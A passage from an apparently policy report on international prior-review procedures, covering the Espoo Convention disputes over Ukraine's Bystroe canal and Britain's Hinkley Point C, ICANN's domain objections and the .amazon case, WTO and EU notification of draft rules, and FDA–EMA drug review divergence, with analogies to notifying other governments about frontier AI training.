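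The commission has three members. Each side appoints a scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a president who has no ties to either country and has not dealt with the matter before. Both governments must give the commission the documents it needs and help it hear witnesses. The commission has two months to give an opinion and can extend this by up to two more. If one side refuses to appoint an expert, the convention's deadlines for filling the seats add another six months, so an uncooperative government could delay the opinion for about ten months. The convention does not expressly require work on the project to stop in the meantime.

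### The Bystroe canal

Ukraine wanted a shipping route between the Danube and the Black Sea through its own part of the Danube delta. According to edie, an environmental news site, it considered the existing route through Romania's Sulina canal too expensive and hoped to create jobs at its river ports. It planned to restore an old channel along the Bystroe arm of the river, in a protected area.

Ukraine told Romania about the project in 2002 but left out information that the convention requires. Ukraine approved the first phase in April 2004 and began work in May. Romania complained to the Implementation Committee that month but did not receive the assessment document until August. This was the first alleged breach that any country had brought to the committee.

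Ukraine denied that the canal was likely to cause significant harm in Romania. According to an American diplomatic cable reprinted by Scoop, Ukraine also argued that the convention did not apply because the work was on Ukrainian territory, an argument that would exempt most of the projects the convention is meant to cover.

Romania asked for an inquiry commission, in which Ukrainian, Romanian and independent experts assessed how significant particular effects of the canal would be. In July 2006, more than two years after Romania's complaint, they unanimously concluded that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. Dredging would alter water levels along the Bystroe arm and destroy floodplain habitat, according to *Finding a common ground for international cooperation*, an article from the ICPDR, the international commission that protects the Danube.

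Rachynska cites a suggestion that Romania complained to protect its own shipping channels from competition. But Ukraine had appointed one of the experts, so their unanimous finding is good evidence that the environmental concern was real.

Despite the finding, a dredger returned on 4 November 2006 to clear silted-up sections of the canal, according to ICPDR's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006). In May 2007, Ukraine wrote to UNECE that it was "studying further" the issues the experts had raised. The Implementation Committee answered that the convention allows no such pause for study, and that Ukraine should have notified Romania immediately. Ukraine's transport ministry had already announced the canal's official opening on 2 May, almost eight months before the date Ukraine later gave for its final decision on the second phase.

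In 2008 the convention's member countries declared Ukraine in breach and issued a caution, a formal warning. They kept it in force at their December 2020 meeting, according to EPL, a Ukrainian environmental law group. In November 2022 Romania and Ukraine signed an agreement on how to notify and consult each other, with a joint commission to handle disputes. Ukraine was dredging again within weeks. Romania summoned the Ukrainian ambassador in February 2023, and Ukraine said it was only keeping the route to the port of Izmail navigable. By then, the Implementation Committee had suspended its Ukrainian cases because of the war.

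The inquiry had some influence on what Ukraine studied. Council of Europe (2009) describes a programme to monitor water, fish and coastal habitats, along with measures that Ukraine attributed to the inquiry's recommendations. Romania's Ministry of Environment has published replies to its comments on a later assessment. The replies state that the inquiry's conclusions guided the choice of cross-border effects to assess. Ukraine also passed a law on environmental assessment. EPL still considered this insufficient, because Ukraine had not cancelled its decision to build the canal and was dredging before it had consulted Romania.

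### Hinkley Point C

Britain approved two EPR reactors at Hinkley Point in Somerset on 19 March 2013. British nuclear regulators had already worked with their French and Finnish colleagues on the EPR's control systems, but Britain did not notify other countries about the plant under the Espoo Convention. According to An Phoblacht (2016), the newspaper of the Irish party Sinn Féin, Britain held that the effects would stay within Somerset and the Severn Estuary. The site is about 150 miles from the Irish coast.

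A severe accident could reach much further. *Hinkley Point C*, a study by Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, modelled a large release of radioactive caesium. About 1,000 becquerels would settle on each square metre of ground across most of Austria, which takes measures to protect farming at 650. The study assumed a severe accident, so these figures don't show how likely one is.

The Implementation Committee first reported a "profound suspicion of non-compliance". According to Energy Voice, it believed Britain should have notified countries that fallout could reach, however unlikely an accident was. By spring 2016 the committee had concluded that Britain was in breach. It recommended that Britain talk to countries that might be affected, including any that could not rule out significant harm, and agree with them whether a notice would still be useful.

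A second committee reached a similar view under the Aarhus Convention, a separate treaty on the public's right to take part in environmental decisions. The committee's findings date from 19 June 2017, according to a record from Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2017). The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* reports the committee's view that, for nuclear plants, authorities must consider how large the effects of an accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small".

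Britain and the committees were using different tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear plant has two reactors that run for 60 years, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a major accident every year. The chance of an accident over that time is about 1 in 8,300, which few people would call likely. If an accident would cost the neighbours 100 billion euros, the expected cost is about 12 million euros. A waste plant with a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 million euros of damage has an expected cost of 6 million. A government that asks whether harm is more likely than not would notify its neighbours about the waste plant but not the reactors.

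The treaty's wording partly supports both sides. The duty covers projects "likely" to cause significant harm, as Britain stressed, but the home country must notify any country it considers "may be" affected. The committee's phrase about countries that cannot exclude harm sets a very low threshold, which much of Europe could meet in the case of a nuclear plant.

In May 2016 a member of parliament asked what the committee's finding meant for the project (Flynn, 2016, *2016 Parliamentary Question to the Department for Energy and Climate Change*). The minister, Andrea Leadsom, replied that the government was confident it had met its obligations, and that the convention's members had yet to adopt the recommendations. According to Irish officials' evidence in Oireachtas (2018), Britain wrote in December that it had no duty to consult because harm abroad was not likely, but asked whether a notice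 would still be useful. The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point* reports that in 2017 a UN body asked Britain to consider refraining from further work at the site.

The members met in Minsk that June and did not endorse the recommendations. They also left other compliance matters in the same draft decision unresolved, so this was not clearly a verdict in Britain's favour. On 28 July, the British energy department wrote to the German government, again denying a breach but offering Germany 12 weeks to comment (BEIS, *Espoo Implemenation Committee Recommendations*, 2017). The letter's annex linked to documents and named the non-technical summary as the most relevant (BEIS, *Hinkley Point C Espoo Transboundary Consultation*, 2017). Britain promised to publish a response to any substantial points. It had approved the plant more than four years earlier, so Germany's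 comments could no longer influence that decision.

Affected governments don't always press the case themselves. Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, complained that Ireland's 2013 reply to the committee left out a prediction by the country's own radiation institute that a large release of radioactive material from the plant would affect Ireland.

### Who decides that harm is likely

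Ukraine and Britain each wanted their own project to go ahead, and each made the first judgement about whether it could harm other countries. A government in that position has a reason to decide that it couldn't, because notifying the neighbours takes time and invites objections, while the penalty for not notifying them may be a caution several years later.

An honest government can also misjudge whether it needs to notify a neighbour. Under the convention, the home country asks the neighbour for local information after the neighbour has agreed to take part, so it decides whether to send a notice before hearing from the people who know most about the possible harm.

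The neighbour can challenge the decision only if it knows about the project. Romania shares a river with Ukraine, and Britain had consulted its own public on Hinkley Point, which made those projects easier to notice. A foreign government would find it much harder to notice that a company was training an AI model. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email.

One remedy is to send a notice for every project on the list and let other countries decide whether they might be affected. Britain has moved some way towards this. In its 2017 letter, it promised to inform Germany of any application for a material change to Hinkley Point C, even if it expected no significant harm abroad. In July 2020 it notified Ireland about Sizewell C, a nuclear plant on the opposite side of England, according to Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application*. The Implementation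 Committee had urged Britain to notify other countries about future nuclear plants, SimplySwitch reports, so the dispute over Hinkley Point may have contributed to the change.

Automatic notices would involve some countries that have little at stake or have commercial motives. This is easier to accept when no country has a veto, because an exaggerated objection takes up the home country's time but cannot stop the project. For frontier AI, the computing power used in training could trigger the notice, as it already does under the EU's AI Act. Few companies train models at that scale, so other governments would probably receive few notices.

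### Has consultation changed projects?

There is very little evidence on how often these consultations change a project's design. UNECE (2000) examined early experience with the convention and concluded that informal contacts between authorities in border regions build trust and keep minor projects out of a rather heavy formal procedure. This is advice on how to run consultations and doesn't measure their effect on designs. There seems to be no study that follows a sample of projects from first notice to final permit and counts the changes that neighbours obtained.

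The two disputes can't fill this gap. Ukraine and Britain both approved their projects before giving their neighbours a proper chance to comment, so neither case shows what consultation does when it comes before approval. The disputes are also unrepresentative, because a project that two governments quietly adjust is much less likely to reach the Implementation Committee.

Sizewell C would be a better case to study. Ireland held a nationwide public consultation. Britain approved the plant two years after the notice and informed the Irish government. A researcher could compare the plans from 2020 with the final permit and check which changes matched Irish comments. This comparison would still miss any changes the developer made before the notice because it expected other countries to object.

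## New internet domains: governments, companies and civil society review applications together

Under the Espoo Convention, the country planning a project decides which neighbours to notify. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses worldwide, instead publishes every application for a new domain. Any government, company or campaign group can respond before the domain goes live.

### Who decides on a new domain

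A top-level domain is the part of an internet address after the last dot, such as .com. ICANN maintains the central list of these domains, and a domain that isn't on the list doesn't work for ordinary users. ICANN can therefore prevent a new domain from launching anywhere in the world, a power no authority had over Libra or has over an AI model.

In 2012 ICANN invited applications for new domains at $185,000 each and received 1,930. Some companies wanted to sell addresses under a general word such as .hotel, and others wanted their own brand as a domain.

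ICANN's board takes the final decision on applications. The rules it applies come from a policy body that includes domain sellers, trademark owners and non-commercial groups. Companies therefore help make the rules, a much larger role than signing declarations, as some have done on AI. Governments sit on the Governmental Advisory Committee, which advises the board but cannot approve or refuse an application. The committee has 184 member states and territories and 41 observer organisations, according to the *New gTLD Report Q1 2026* (2026) by Markmonitor, a company that manages domains for large brands. Until 2016, the US Commerce Department also had to authorise changes to the central list of top-level domains.

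### Three ways to object

Governments had long asked for a way to object without paying a fee, according to JPNIC (2012), which manages internet addresses in Japan. ICANN responded in 2011 by adding early warnings to the rules. A government can issue one without anyone else's agreement. The warning doesn't stop the application, but in 2012 an applicant who withdrew soon after receiving one got back 80 per cent of the application fee, CircleID reports.

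The whole committee can also advise the board to refuse an application if no member formally objects to the advice. Under the 2012 rules, this consensus advice created a strong presumption that the board should refuse.

Companies and community groups can file a formal objection to an application, and an independent panel rules on it. CircleID's *The Fight For A String* (2026) lists four grounds: confusion with another domain, infringement of legal rights, conflict with the public interest, and opposition from the community that the name targets. A successful objection can end an application. Governments can also file objections, and ICANN pays an independent objector to file them on behalf of the public.

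### What the warnings achieved

Governments issued 242 early warnings on 20 November 2012. ICANN, which had expected no more than 500 applications, had planned for the warnings to come about 60 days after it published the names, but they took about five months.

Australia issued 129 of the 242 early warnings, more than half. Germany came next with 20 and France with 19, according to CircleID's *First Insights from the GAC Early Warnings on New Top-Level Domains* (2012). The United States issued only a few, including some against .army, .navy and .airforce, according to TheDomains' *GAC Issues 242 Early Warnings To New gTLD's Applicants* (2012).

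About 100 of the warnings concerned companies that wanted exclusive use of a general word. Johnson & Johnson had applied for .baby and Google for .blog, according to IP-Watch's *Governments Early Warning Notes Issued on New Internet Domains* (2012). The committee had earlier strongly opposed .xxx, a domain for pornography, yet no government warned against any name related to sex. Murphy (2012), in *Australia leads the charge as governments file 242 new gTLD warnings*, suggests that perhaps no government wanted to be singled out as opposing pornography.

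Many warnings were mild. The committee's own notice, which Monge (2012) forwarded to other non-profit groups, describes them as mainly requests for information or clarity.

ICANN's *New gTLD* (2016) records the status, as of July 2016, of the 187 applications that had received warnings. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for the other applications.

| | With a warning | Without a warning |
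|---|---|---|
| Applications | 187 | 1,743 |
| Withdrawn | 64 (34%) | 516 (30%) |
| Live | 84 (45%) | 1,081 (62%) |

Applicants who received a warning were only slightly more likely to withdraw. The gap in the last row is larger, but rivalry between applicants explains at least some of it. For example, seven applicants wanted .hotel, and only one could have it. Governments usually sent the same warning to every rival for a name, so warned applications would have been more likely to fail even if the warnings had no effect.

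The warnings may have had more effect on the domains that went live. Of these 84, 50 had added binding public commitments to their contracts, mostly in sensitive or regulated fields such as .tax, .doctor and .casino. It is hard to attribute these commitments to the warnings, because the full committee asked for similar safeguards a few months later.

### Safeguards for whole groups of domains

At a meeting of 61 members in Beijing in April 2013, the committee named 183 domains that it thought needed safeguards, including 45 in finance and 22 in health and fitness. It also listed 61 general words that companies wanted to keep for themselves. Applicants sent 728 responses about the safeguards list, many from companies whose domains were not on it.

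The board adopted a weaker version of the safeguards. The committee wanted the companies running 44 domains in highly regulated fields to check that customers held the right licences, but the board required only that customers declare that they did. Someone without a medical licence could get an address under a medical domain by making a false declaration, and the company would not have to act until someone complained.

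An ICANN review team later found that this kind of general advice was harder to apply to particular applications than the individual warnings were.

Advice about a single name had more effect. Markmonitor lists 20 applications that the committee discussed by name in 2013 and 2014, leaving out rival bids for .spa and .wine. Applicants withdrew eight of them, ICANN refused five, and seven are live. The advice ranged from opposition to requests for more talks, so government opposition does not explain all 13 failures. But the failure rate is far higher than among applications that had only received a warning.

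Sometimes the objectors didn't need consensus. According to Domaining Africa's *The GAC Advices on New gTLD Applications Including Closed Generics*, which reprints the Beijing advice, only some members of the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) raised concerns about religious names. ICANN still turned down .islam and .halal.

### The .amazon dispute

In 2012 Amazon applied for .amazon and for versions of the name in Chinese and Japanese. It owned trademarks for the word in many countries and wanted the domains for its own business. The Amazon is also a region that eight South American countries share. ICANN's rules protected certain place names, such as those of countries and capital cities, but not the Amazon.

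Brazil and Peru issued an early warning in November 2012, with support from some of their neighbours. They argued that if one company had exclusive rights to the domain, nobody could use it to protect and promote the region, or to bring together websites about the people who live there.

The committee couldn't agree on advice in Beijing because the United States opposed it. The American government did not accept that sovereignty gave a country rights over a geographical term. In July 2013, before a meeting in Durban, it repeated this view but said it would stay neutral on .amazon and several other names, so that the committee could reach consensus if nobody else objected. Nobody else objected, and the committee advised the board to refuse all three of Amazon's applications, without giving reasons.

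ICANN's independent objector had separately filed a formal objection on behalf of the region's communities, but a panel dismissed it in January 2014. A legal expert ICANN consulted also concluded that no legal rule required ICANN to refuse the applications. In May 2014, the board members responsible for new domains still followed the committee's advice and refused them.

Amazon challenged the refusal through ICANN's independent review process, which works much like arbitration. In July 2017 a majority of the panel ruled that the board had been wrong to defer to the governments without judging for itself whether there was a good public-interest reason to refuse. The panel held that the governments' committee did not have to write down its reasons, but that the board had to be able to find them in the record. By then ICANN had changed its bylaws to require the committee to explain its advice.

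The board then encouraged Amazon and the eight countries to negotiate. The countries wanted a share in running the domain, but Amazon refused. In May 2019 the board accepted Amazon's final offer without the countries' agreement. Amazon promised not to use up to 1,500 names with cultural meaning in the region, and to give each country and their joint treaty organisation one address for non-commercial use. The domains went live in 2020, eight years after Amazon had applied, and a frontier AI model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended.

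The South American governments raised an effect that neither ICANN, following its rules, nor Amazon's home government would have noticed, but it is less clear that this effect was a serious harm. Amazon had used amazon.com since the 1990s without any obvious damage to the region, and people there mostly write the name as Amazonas, Amazonia or Amazônia. The region lost the chance to use .amazon itself, but nobody could say what that chance was worth. This made it hard for the countries to give the board a reason to refuse, and for the two sides to agree on a price.

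### How the consensus rule gave power to a few

Until July 2013 the United States could protect an American company on its own by objecting to the committee's advice. Once it chose not to object, opposition from a few countries became the advice of the whole committee, although most members had only stayed silent. The United States may have given way to show that ICANN listened to other governments, since some of them wanted to move control of the internet to the United Nations.

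Consensus becomes much harder to reach as a group grows. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance of formally objecting to a piece of advice, independently of the others. With the 61 members who attended in Beijing, the chance that nobody objects is 0.98⁶¹, or 29 per cent. With all 184 current members, it would be about 2 per cent. The committee agrees more often than this because most governments don't spend effort on names that hardly concern them. The consensus rule therefore gives the most influence to the few governments that care strongly about a case.

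The applicant's persistence also mattered. Patagonia, an American clothing company, withdrew its application for .patagonia after a similar objection, while Amazon could afford to fight for years and won.

DotConnectAfrica, a much smaller applicant, had less success with .africa. CircleID counted 17 warnings against its bid, and the committee reached consensus against it in Beijing. The rules required applicants for a continent's name to have substantial support from governments there, and the African Union supported a rival. DotConnectAfrica won an independent review in 2015, but ICANN then rejected its application because it lacked that support.

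### How civil society fared

Civil society has formal roles in ICANN. Individual internet users have their own advisory committee, and non-commercial groups help write policy. These roles gave civil society some say over the rules but were little help in disputes over particular names.

The 2012 rules gave priority to an applicant that represented a genuine community over commercial rivals for the same name. One applicant for .gay had the backing of gay and lesbian organisations in many countries. It needed 14 out of 16 points to get priority, but the outside firm that assessed communities twice gave it 10. A commercial rival eventually obtained the domain.

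Governments were unhappy with these assessments too. At a meeting in Mumbai in March 2026, Jorge Cancio said there had been "a lot of issues" with them and with the firm's work, according to ICANN's transcript, *GAC Discussion on New gTLD Program Next Round* (2026). Shortly before, ICANN staff had told another participant that the committee would have no part in choosing the new assessor, but that the public could comment on its guidelines.

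Markmonitor reports that, for the current round, the non-commercial groups plan to assess how some applications would affect human rights, though they have not made clear how they will choose them. The users' committee is preparing to file formal objections on public-interest grounds.

### The round that opened in 2026

ICANN accepted applications for new domains from 30 April to 12 August 2026, for the first time since 2012. The fee had risen to 227,000 dollars, although applicants with little money could get a discount of 75 to 85 per cent.

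Early warnings still need no consensus, and the committee's observers can now issue them as well as its members. Marco Hogewoning, who presented the draft procedure in Mumbai, said a government must describe the problem it sees and preferably suggest a solution. The committee's leaders and staff check that each warning is complete. ICANN will also pay for one formal objection and one appeal by each national government. This should help poorer countries, which can issue warnings for free but might otherwise be unable to afford a formal objection, the stronger tool.

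ICANN has settled the dispute over domains like .baby by barring companies from reserving a generic word for their own use, unless it is also their trademark. It has also banned private deals between competing applicants, according to National Law Review's *ICANN Announces Reveal Day and Key Deadlines for 2026 New gTLD Round* (2026). In the 2012 round, an applicant could pay its competitors to withdraw.

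On 17 November ICANN confirmed that 1,610 applications would proceed. According to CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026), 864 came from North America and 504 from Europe, but only 16 from Africa and 11 from Latin America and the Caribbean. Most governments will therefore be reviewing other countries' companies. The most popular name in October was .agent, with 13 applicants, including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

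Governments have until 16 March 2027 to issue warnings. To read every application by then, an official would have to get through about 14 a day, including weekends. Few governments are likely to try, so the result may again depend on whether one of them does what Australia did in 2012. By June 2026, only about 20 members and observers had answered a survey on the committee's influence, according to ICANN's *GAC Leadership and Operations Update* (2026).

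The public can comment until the same date. ICANN also struggled to find independent objectors. It extended the deadline for candidates twice before announcing its choices on 23 October, less than four weeks before the objection period began (ICANN, *2026 Round News*, 2026). ICANN has not yet approved any of the new domains, and its staff said in March that they expected to be processing applications throughout 2030.

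## What studies of many reviews show

ICANN's 2012 round had enough applications to compare those that drew a government warning with those that didn't. Most of the other cases are single events that people remember because something striking happened. The 737 MAX, for example, is little help in judging how often foreign regulators catch a fault in an ordinary aircraft. Trade officials and drug regulators have examined thousands of rules and products in advance, and researchers have counted some of the results.

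### Trade rules at the World Trade Organization

A national safety rule can keep out foreign goods, intentionally or not. The World Trade Organization (WTO) therefore requires governments to notify each other of draft technical rules that depart from international standards and may significantly affect trade. Other governments must get a reasonable time to comment, and the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade recommends at least 60 days. According to CUTS Geneva's *WTO Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade* (2023), each government must also run an enquiry point, an office that answers foreign questions about its rules.

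A government that is still unhappy can raise a "specific trade concern" before the whole committee. According to tralac's *Record number of new trade concerns raised in standards committee in 2014*, members use these discussions to add pressure, look for allies, or warn early that a draft will cause trouble. The committee can't forbid a rule, so the objector gets a hearing but no veto, as a neighbour does under the Espoo Convention. The objector can still start a formal trade dispute later.

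Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini (2020), in *The role of WTO committees through the lens of specific trade concerns*, analysed the content of 555 trade concerns from 1995 to 2018, separating requests for information from complaints that a rule broke the agreement. They concluded that members learn more from the discussions than from the notices alone, hold each other to account, and settle disagreements without litigation. All three worked for the WTO, so they were to some extent judging their own employer.

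It is much harder to find out how many concerns end in a change to the rule. The committee has no formal procedure for reporting settlements, as tralac points out, although the WTO's committee on food safety and animal and plant health has one. Few concerns become formal disputes, but the rest weren't necessarily resolved. A country may drop a complaint because it got what it wanted, or because a formal dispute would cost more than the lost trade is worth.

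Developing countries take part more than one might expect. In 2014 they objected to 63 of the 85 measures the committee discussed. Business and Maritime West Africa reports that in another year developing members raised 60 per cent of the 40 new concerns. That year 17 African countries sent 46 per cent of the notifications, and Burundi and Rwanda were among the ten most frequent senders.

These figures are less encouraging for the poorest countries than they look. WTO members decide for themselves whether they count as developing, and the group has included China and India. A country that notifies others of its own rules also doesn't necessarily influence theirs. Members sent a record 5,206 notifications that year, so a ministry would have had to read 100 a week to keep up.

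The 40 new concerns amount to fewer than one per 100 notifications. The other drafts may have been harmless, officials may have settled problems by email, or nobody abroad may have read the drafts. Concerns also cluster where exporters have a lot to lose. Cororaton and Orden (2019), in *The Importance of Technical Barriers to Agri-Food Trade*, counted 548 concerns between 1995 and 2017, 212 of them about food and farm products.

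### The EU's three-month standstill

EU members have had a stricter procedure since 1984. A government must send the European Commission any draft technical rule on products or online services and wait three months before adopting it, according to EUmonitor's summary.

During the standstill, the Commission and the other governments can send comments, which the drafting government should take into account as far as possible. They can also issue a detailed opinion, a formal objection that the draft may create a barrier to trade. A detailed opinion extends the standstill to a total of six months for goods or four for online services, and the drafting government has to report how it proposes to respond. It can still adopt the rule, but the Commission may then take it to court.

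The EU's duty to notify gets much of its force from *CIA Security* (1996), a Belgian case about burglar alarms. The Court of Justice ruled that national courts may not enforce a technical rule against anyone if the government failed to notify it. A company accused of breaking a rule therefore has good reason to check whether the government notified the rule. Under the Espoo Convention, by contrast, Ukraine had begun work on its canal about four years before it received a caution.

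Even this penalty doesn't produce full compliance. The European Commission reports in *The Operation of the Single Market Transparency Directive from 2016 to 2020* (2022) that almost every member state failed to notify some drafts between 2017 and 2019, though most missed no more than ten a year.

| 2016–2020 | Number |
|---|---|
| Drafts that governments notified | 3,553 |
| Detailed opinions from the Commission | 212 |
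| Detailed opinions from member states | 243 |
| Comments from the Commission | 816 |
| Comments from member states | 475 |
| Drafts that governments withdrew | 217 |
| Withdrawals after a detailed opinion from the Commission | 30 |

The Commission formally objected to about 6 per cent of the drafts. Several governments and the Commission may object to the same draft, so adding up their detailed opinions could count some drafts more than once. Between 6 and 13 per cent of drafts drew at least one detailed opinion.

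Far fewer drafts demonstrably changed. Governments answered 87 per cent of the Commission's detailed opinions, and the Commission was satisfied with 45 per cent of the answers, which covered about 80 drafts. Adding the 30 withdrawals, some of which may be among the 80, suggests that a Commission objection changed the course of 2 or 3 per cent of all drafts. This estimate is uncertain because a government giving a satisfactory answer is only stating what it intends to do, and some governments withdrew drafts because they had lost interest. The estimate also leaves out changes that governments made in response to comments or to each other's objections.

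The review of national drone rules was one of the clearer successes. Several countries drafted their own rules for drone equipment while the EU was preparing common ones. After the Commission objected, each country either followed the Commission's recommendations or withdrew its draft.

A government can ask to skip the standstill in an emergency. The Commission agreed to 283 of 346 such requests, most of them in 2020, when the pandemic began. Governments sent the Commission about 150 pandemic measures only after adopting them. Some early national restrictions threatened to keep masks and gowns from hospitals in other member states, and led those states to impose their own restrictions. The standstill was therefore weakest at a time when one country's measures could seriously affect its neighbours. The Commission still reviewed the measures and helped governments correct some of them.

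Member states seem to be objecting less often. They issued 157 detailed opinions in 2012 and 2013 and 131 in 2014 and 2015, or about 79 and 66 a year, according to a European Parliament summary. Between 2016 and 2020 the average was 49 a year. Perhaps the drafts improved, or officials had less time to read them. Italy, Spain, Austria and Poland were among the most active, and the first three were particularly interested in food and farming.

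Anyone can read the drafts online and respond during the standstill. The Commission received 144 such responses in 2016 and 597 in 2020. It says they help officials detect barriers to trade, but doesn't report how many drafts changed because of them.

### How many objections are right

You can't tell from an objection rate how much harm a review prevents. Suppose governments notify 1,000 drafts and others object to 105. The invented figures below describe two ways this could happen.

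| | Careful reviewers | Poor reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful drafts | 100 | 20 |
| Harmful drafts that draw an objection | 60 | 10 |
| Harmless drafts that draw an objection | 45 | 95 |
| All objections | 105 | 105 |

The careful reviewers catch 60 harmful drafts and are right more than half the time, while the poor reviewers catch 10 and are wrong nine times out of ten. Both groups raise 105 objections, so someone who sees only that total can't tell them apart. To do so, a researcher would need to check what happened after the drafts took effect, including some that nobody objected to.

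Trade reviews also look for a different kind of harm. In the EU, common problems included unclear wording and a missing clause to admit goods from other member states. These problems matter to exporters, but they don't injure people the way a dangerous drug does. Objectors usually want a government to loosen a restriction on a product, whereas a country worried about an AI model would often want a restriction tightened. The trade figures show that dozens of governments can exchange drafts and objections on a fixed timetable, year after year, but are much weaker evidence that governments would find a hidden danger in a product.

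### Where American and European drug regulators disagree

Medicines are a closer comparison, because regulators examine a product and can refuse it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a drug. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) examines the drug and makes a recommendation, and the European Commission then decides.

*A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019), a study by officials of the two agencies, examined 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 on which both had reached a result. The agencies' first decisions matched in 91 per cent of cases. Agreement rose to 98 per cent after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for another examination. Only two drugs, ataluren for a muscle-wasting disease and the fertility treatment corifollitropin alfa, still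 had approval in Europe but not in America.

In most of the early splits, the FDA turned down a drug that the EMA had approved. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that when the FDA later approved such drugs, it had usually just received data that the EMA already had during its first review. The agencies had disagreed partly because they had different data. Some of these splits might never have occurred if the agencies had compared files at the start, as the nuclear regulators did with the EPR.

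In other cases regulators read the same evidence differently. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease after a trial in which patients who took it made fewer hospital visits for painful crises, on average, than those who took a placebo. The EMA's committee judged that the main study did not show that the drug reduced either crises or visits. The second review made a difference, but their disagreement doesn't show which regulator was right. Either European patients lost a treatment that works, or American patients are taking one that doesn't. Paquet lists further grounds for disagreement, including manufacturing quality and data reliability.

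High agreement doesn't prove the agencies are right either. They mostly read trials that the same company ran, so both may miss a side effect that the trials were too small to detect. They also cooperate through joint expert groups, which the EMA says don't make joint decisions but may have helped align the two agencies' thinking.

The sample also matters, because Kashoki and colleagues could compare only drugs that companies had submitted to both agencies. RAPS's *FDA approves more orphan drugs with specific cancer pediatric indications over EMA* describes a comparison of roughly 344 products for rare diseases. The FDA alone had approved 102 of them, and the EMA alone had approved 8. Most of these differences don't show disagreement between the agencies, because for 86 per cent of the products without European approval, the company had never applied to the EMA. The EMA had doubts about the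 balance of benefits and risks for only about 14 products, or 4 per cent of the whole sample.

*Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) reports that the gap for rare-disease drugs is growing. Part of the gap consists of drugs that both sides have approved but that only the United States classes as rare-disease drugs eligible for special incentives. Counting these as disagreements about safety would be misleading.

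The agencies agree much less when the evidence is thin. Each has a scheme that gives extra support to promising drugs during development. RAPS also describes a study of 151 requests made to both schemes, in which the agencies agreed on 62 per cent. Both granted 42 of the requests, and both refused 51. This agreement was only moderately better than chance. If each agency had granted as many requests as it did but chosen them at random, they would have agreed on 43 to 50 per cent, depending on how many of the other 58 each one granted.

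Disagreements usually arose from different readings of the same data or different rules for the two schemes. Reviewers of an unreleased AI model might disagree about as often, since the tests are new and nobody has yet seen the model in wide use.

### What a later reviewer can see

Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, followed 36 cancer drugs that the FDA approved before any other regulator, between 2019 and 2023, using a fast route that accepts early evidence. By January 2025 the EU had approved 28, Australia 20 and Japan 15. The researchers counted every drug without an approval record as not approved, so the others may have failed review or never been submitted.

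The agencies mostly relied on the same trials, but the EMA often used later results, with a median difference of 136 days. This was only partly because companies applied to the EMA later, by a median of 27 days. The European reviews also took longer, which gave the trials time to produce more data. Of the trials behind the FDA's approvals, 97 per cent had fewer than 200 patients in the main analysis, compared with 79 per cent for the EMA.

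A later reviewer can therefore know more without being more skilful. But patients wait in the meantime, and some have few other options.

### Cancer drugs under parallel review

The FDA launched Project Orbis in May 2019 so that several countries could review a cancer drug at about the same time. The partners, according to FDA's *Project Orbis*, are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A company applies in each country, and the regulators exchange information but decide separately.

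The first review, with Australia and Canada, was meant to reveal any differences between the three countries' teams. The teams found only minor differences in the drug labels, and Canada approved a slightly different use than the United States did, according to FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*.

*Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) reports that the FDA had approved 101 drugs or new uses through Orbis by early September 2024. At least one partner had approved 88 of these, and the partners were still examining the other 13. One of the paper's listed affiliations is the drug company Eli Lilly, which has an interest in quick approvals.

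Regulators usually do less joint work in a "parallel review" than the name suggests. Skerritt and colleagues describe three kinds of application. In the first, the partner receives the file at about the same time as the FDA, and in the second, more than 30 days later. Partners attend the FDA's review meetings in both. In the third kind, which is the most common, the company typically applies to the partner after the FDA has approved the drug, and the partner attends no meetings. This resembles reliance more than joint examination, although the partner still decides for itself.

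Orbis has made drugs available sooner. *Project Orbis*, by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, compares 31 Orbis applications from 2020 and 2021 with 41 other cancer applications. Companies applied in Switzerland 33 days after applying to the FDA, instead of 168, and the Swiss review took about 236 days instead of 314, which together saved roughly seven months. Some of the difference may come from the choice of drugs, because Orbis takes only those that the FDA has already given priority.

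Results in other countries were less consistent. Compared with those for other cancer drugs, reviews were 77 days shorter in Canada and 94 days shorter in Singapore, but 23 days longer in Australia and 50 days longer in Brazil. Most countries gained more from receiving applications earlier. In Australia, companies applied 395 days sooner than for other cancer drugs.

It is less clear that parallel review catches more mistakes. Regulators at a cancer conference called international collaboration a "reality check" on difficult applications, according to Citeline's *Project Orbis, 'Cluster' Calls Validate Global Regulators’ Drug Application Concerns*. This is useful if a regulator would otherwise have dropped a justified doubt. Skerritt and colleagues also cite studies in which regulators in Orbis agreed more often. But they may agree more because they have corrected each other's errors, or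 because smaller agencies defer to the FDA, which has far more cancer specialists. A fair test would look at what happened to the patients and whether jointly reviewed drugs later needed fewer new warnings or withdrawals than similar drugs each country reviewed alone.

The Access Consortium, whose members are Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, goes further and divides the work. Typically one agency reads each main scientific part of the file, and the others check its report and agree on a single list of questions. The members had approved 60 new drugs this way by the end of 2023. Dividing the work saves effort, but it may make the first reader's mistakes harder to catch. It was also too slow for Covid-19 drugs and vaccines, so the members shared information instead.

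### Testing financial products in several countries

The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), which financial regulators launched in 2019, tried something closer to a joint test. A company would run a limited trial of a new financial product in several countries at once, observed by those countries' regulators.

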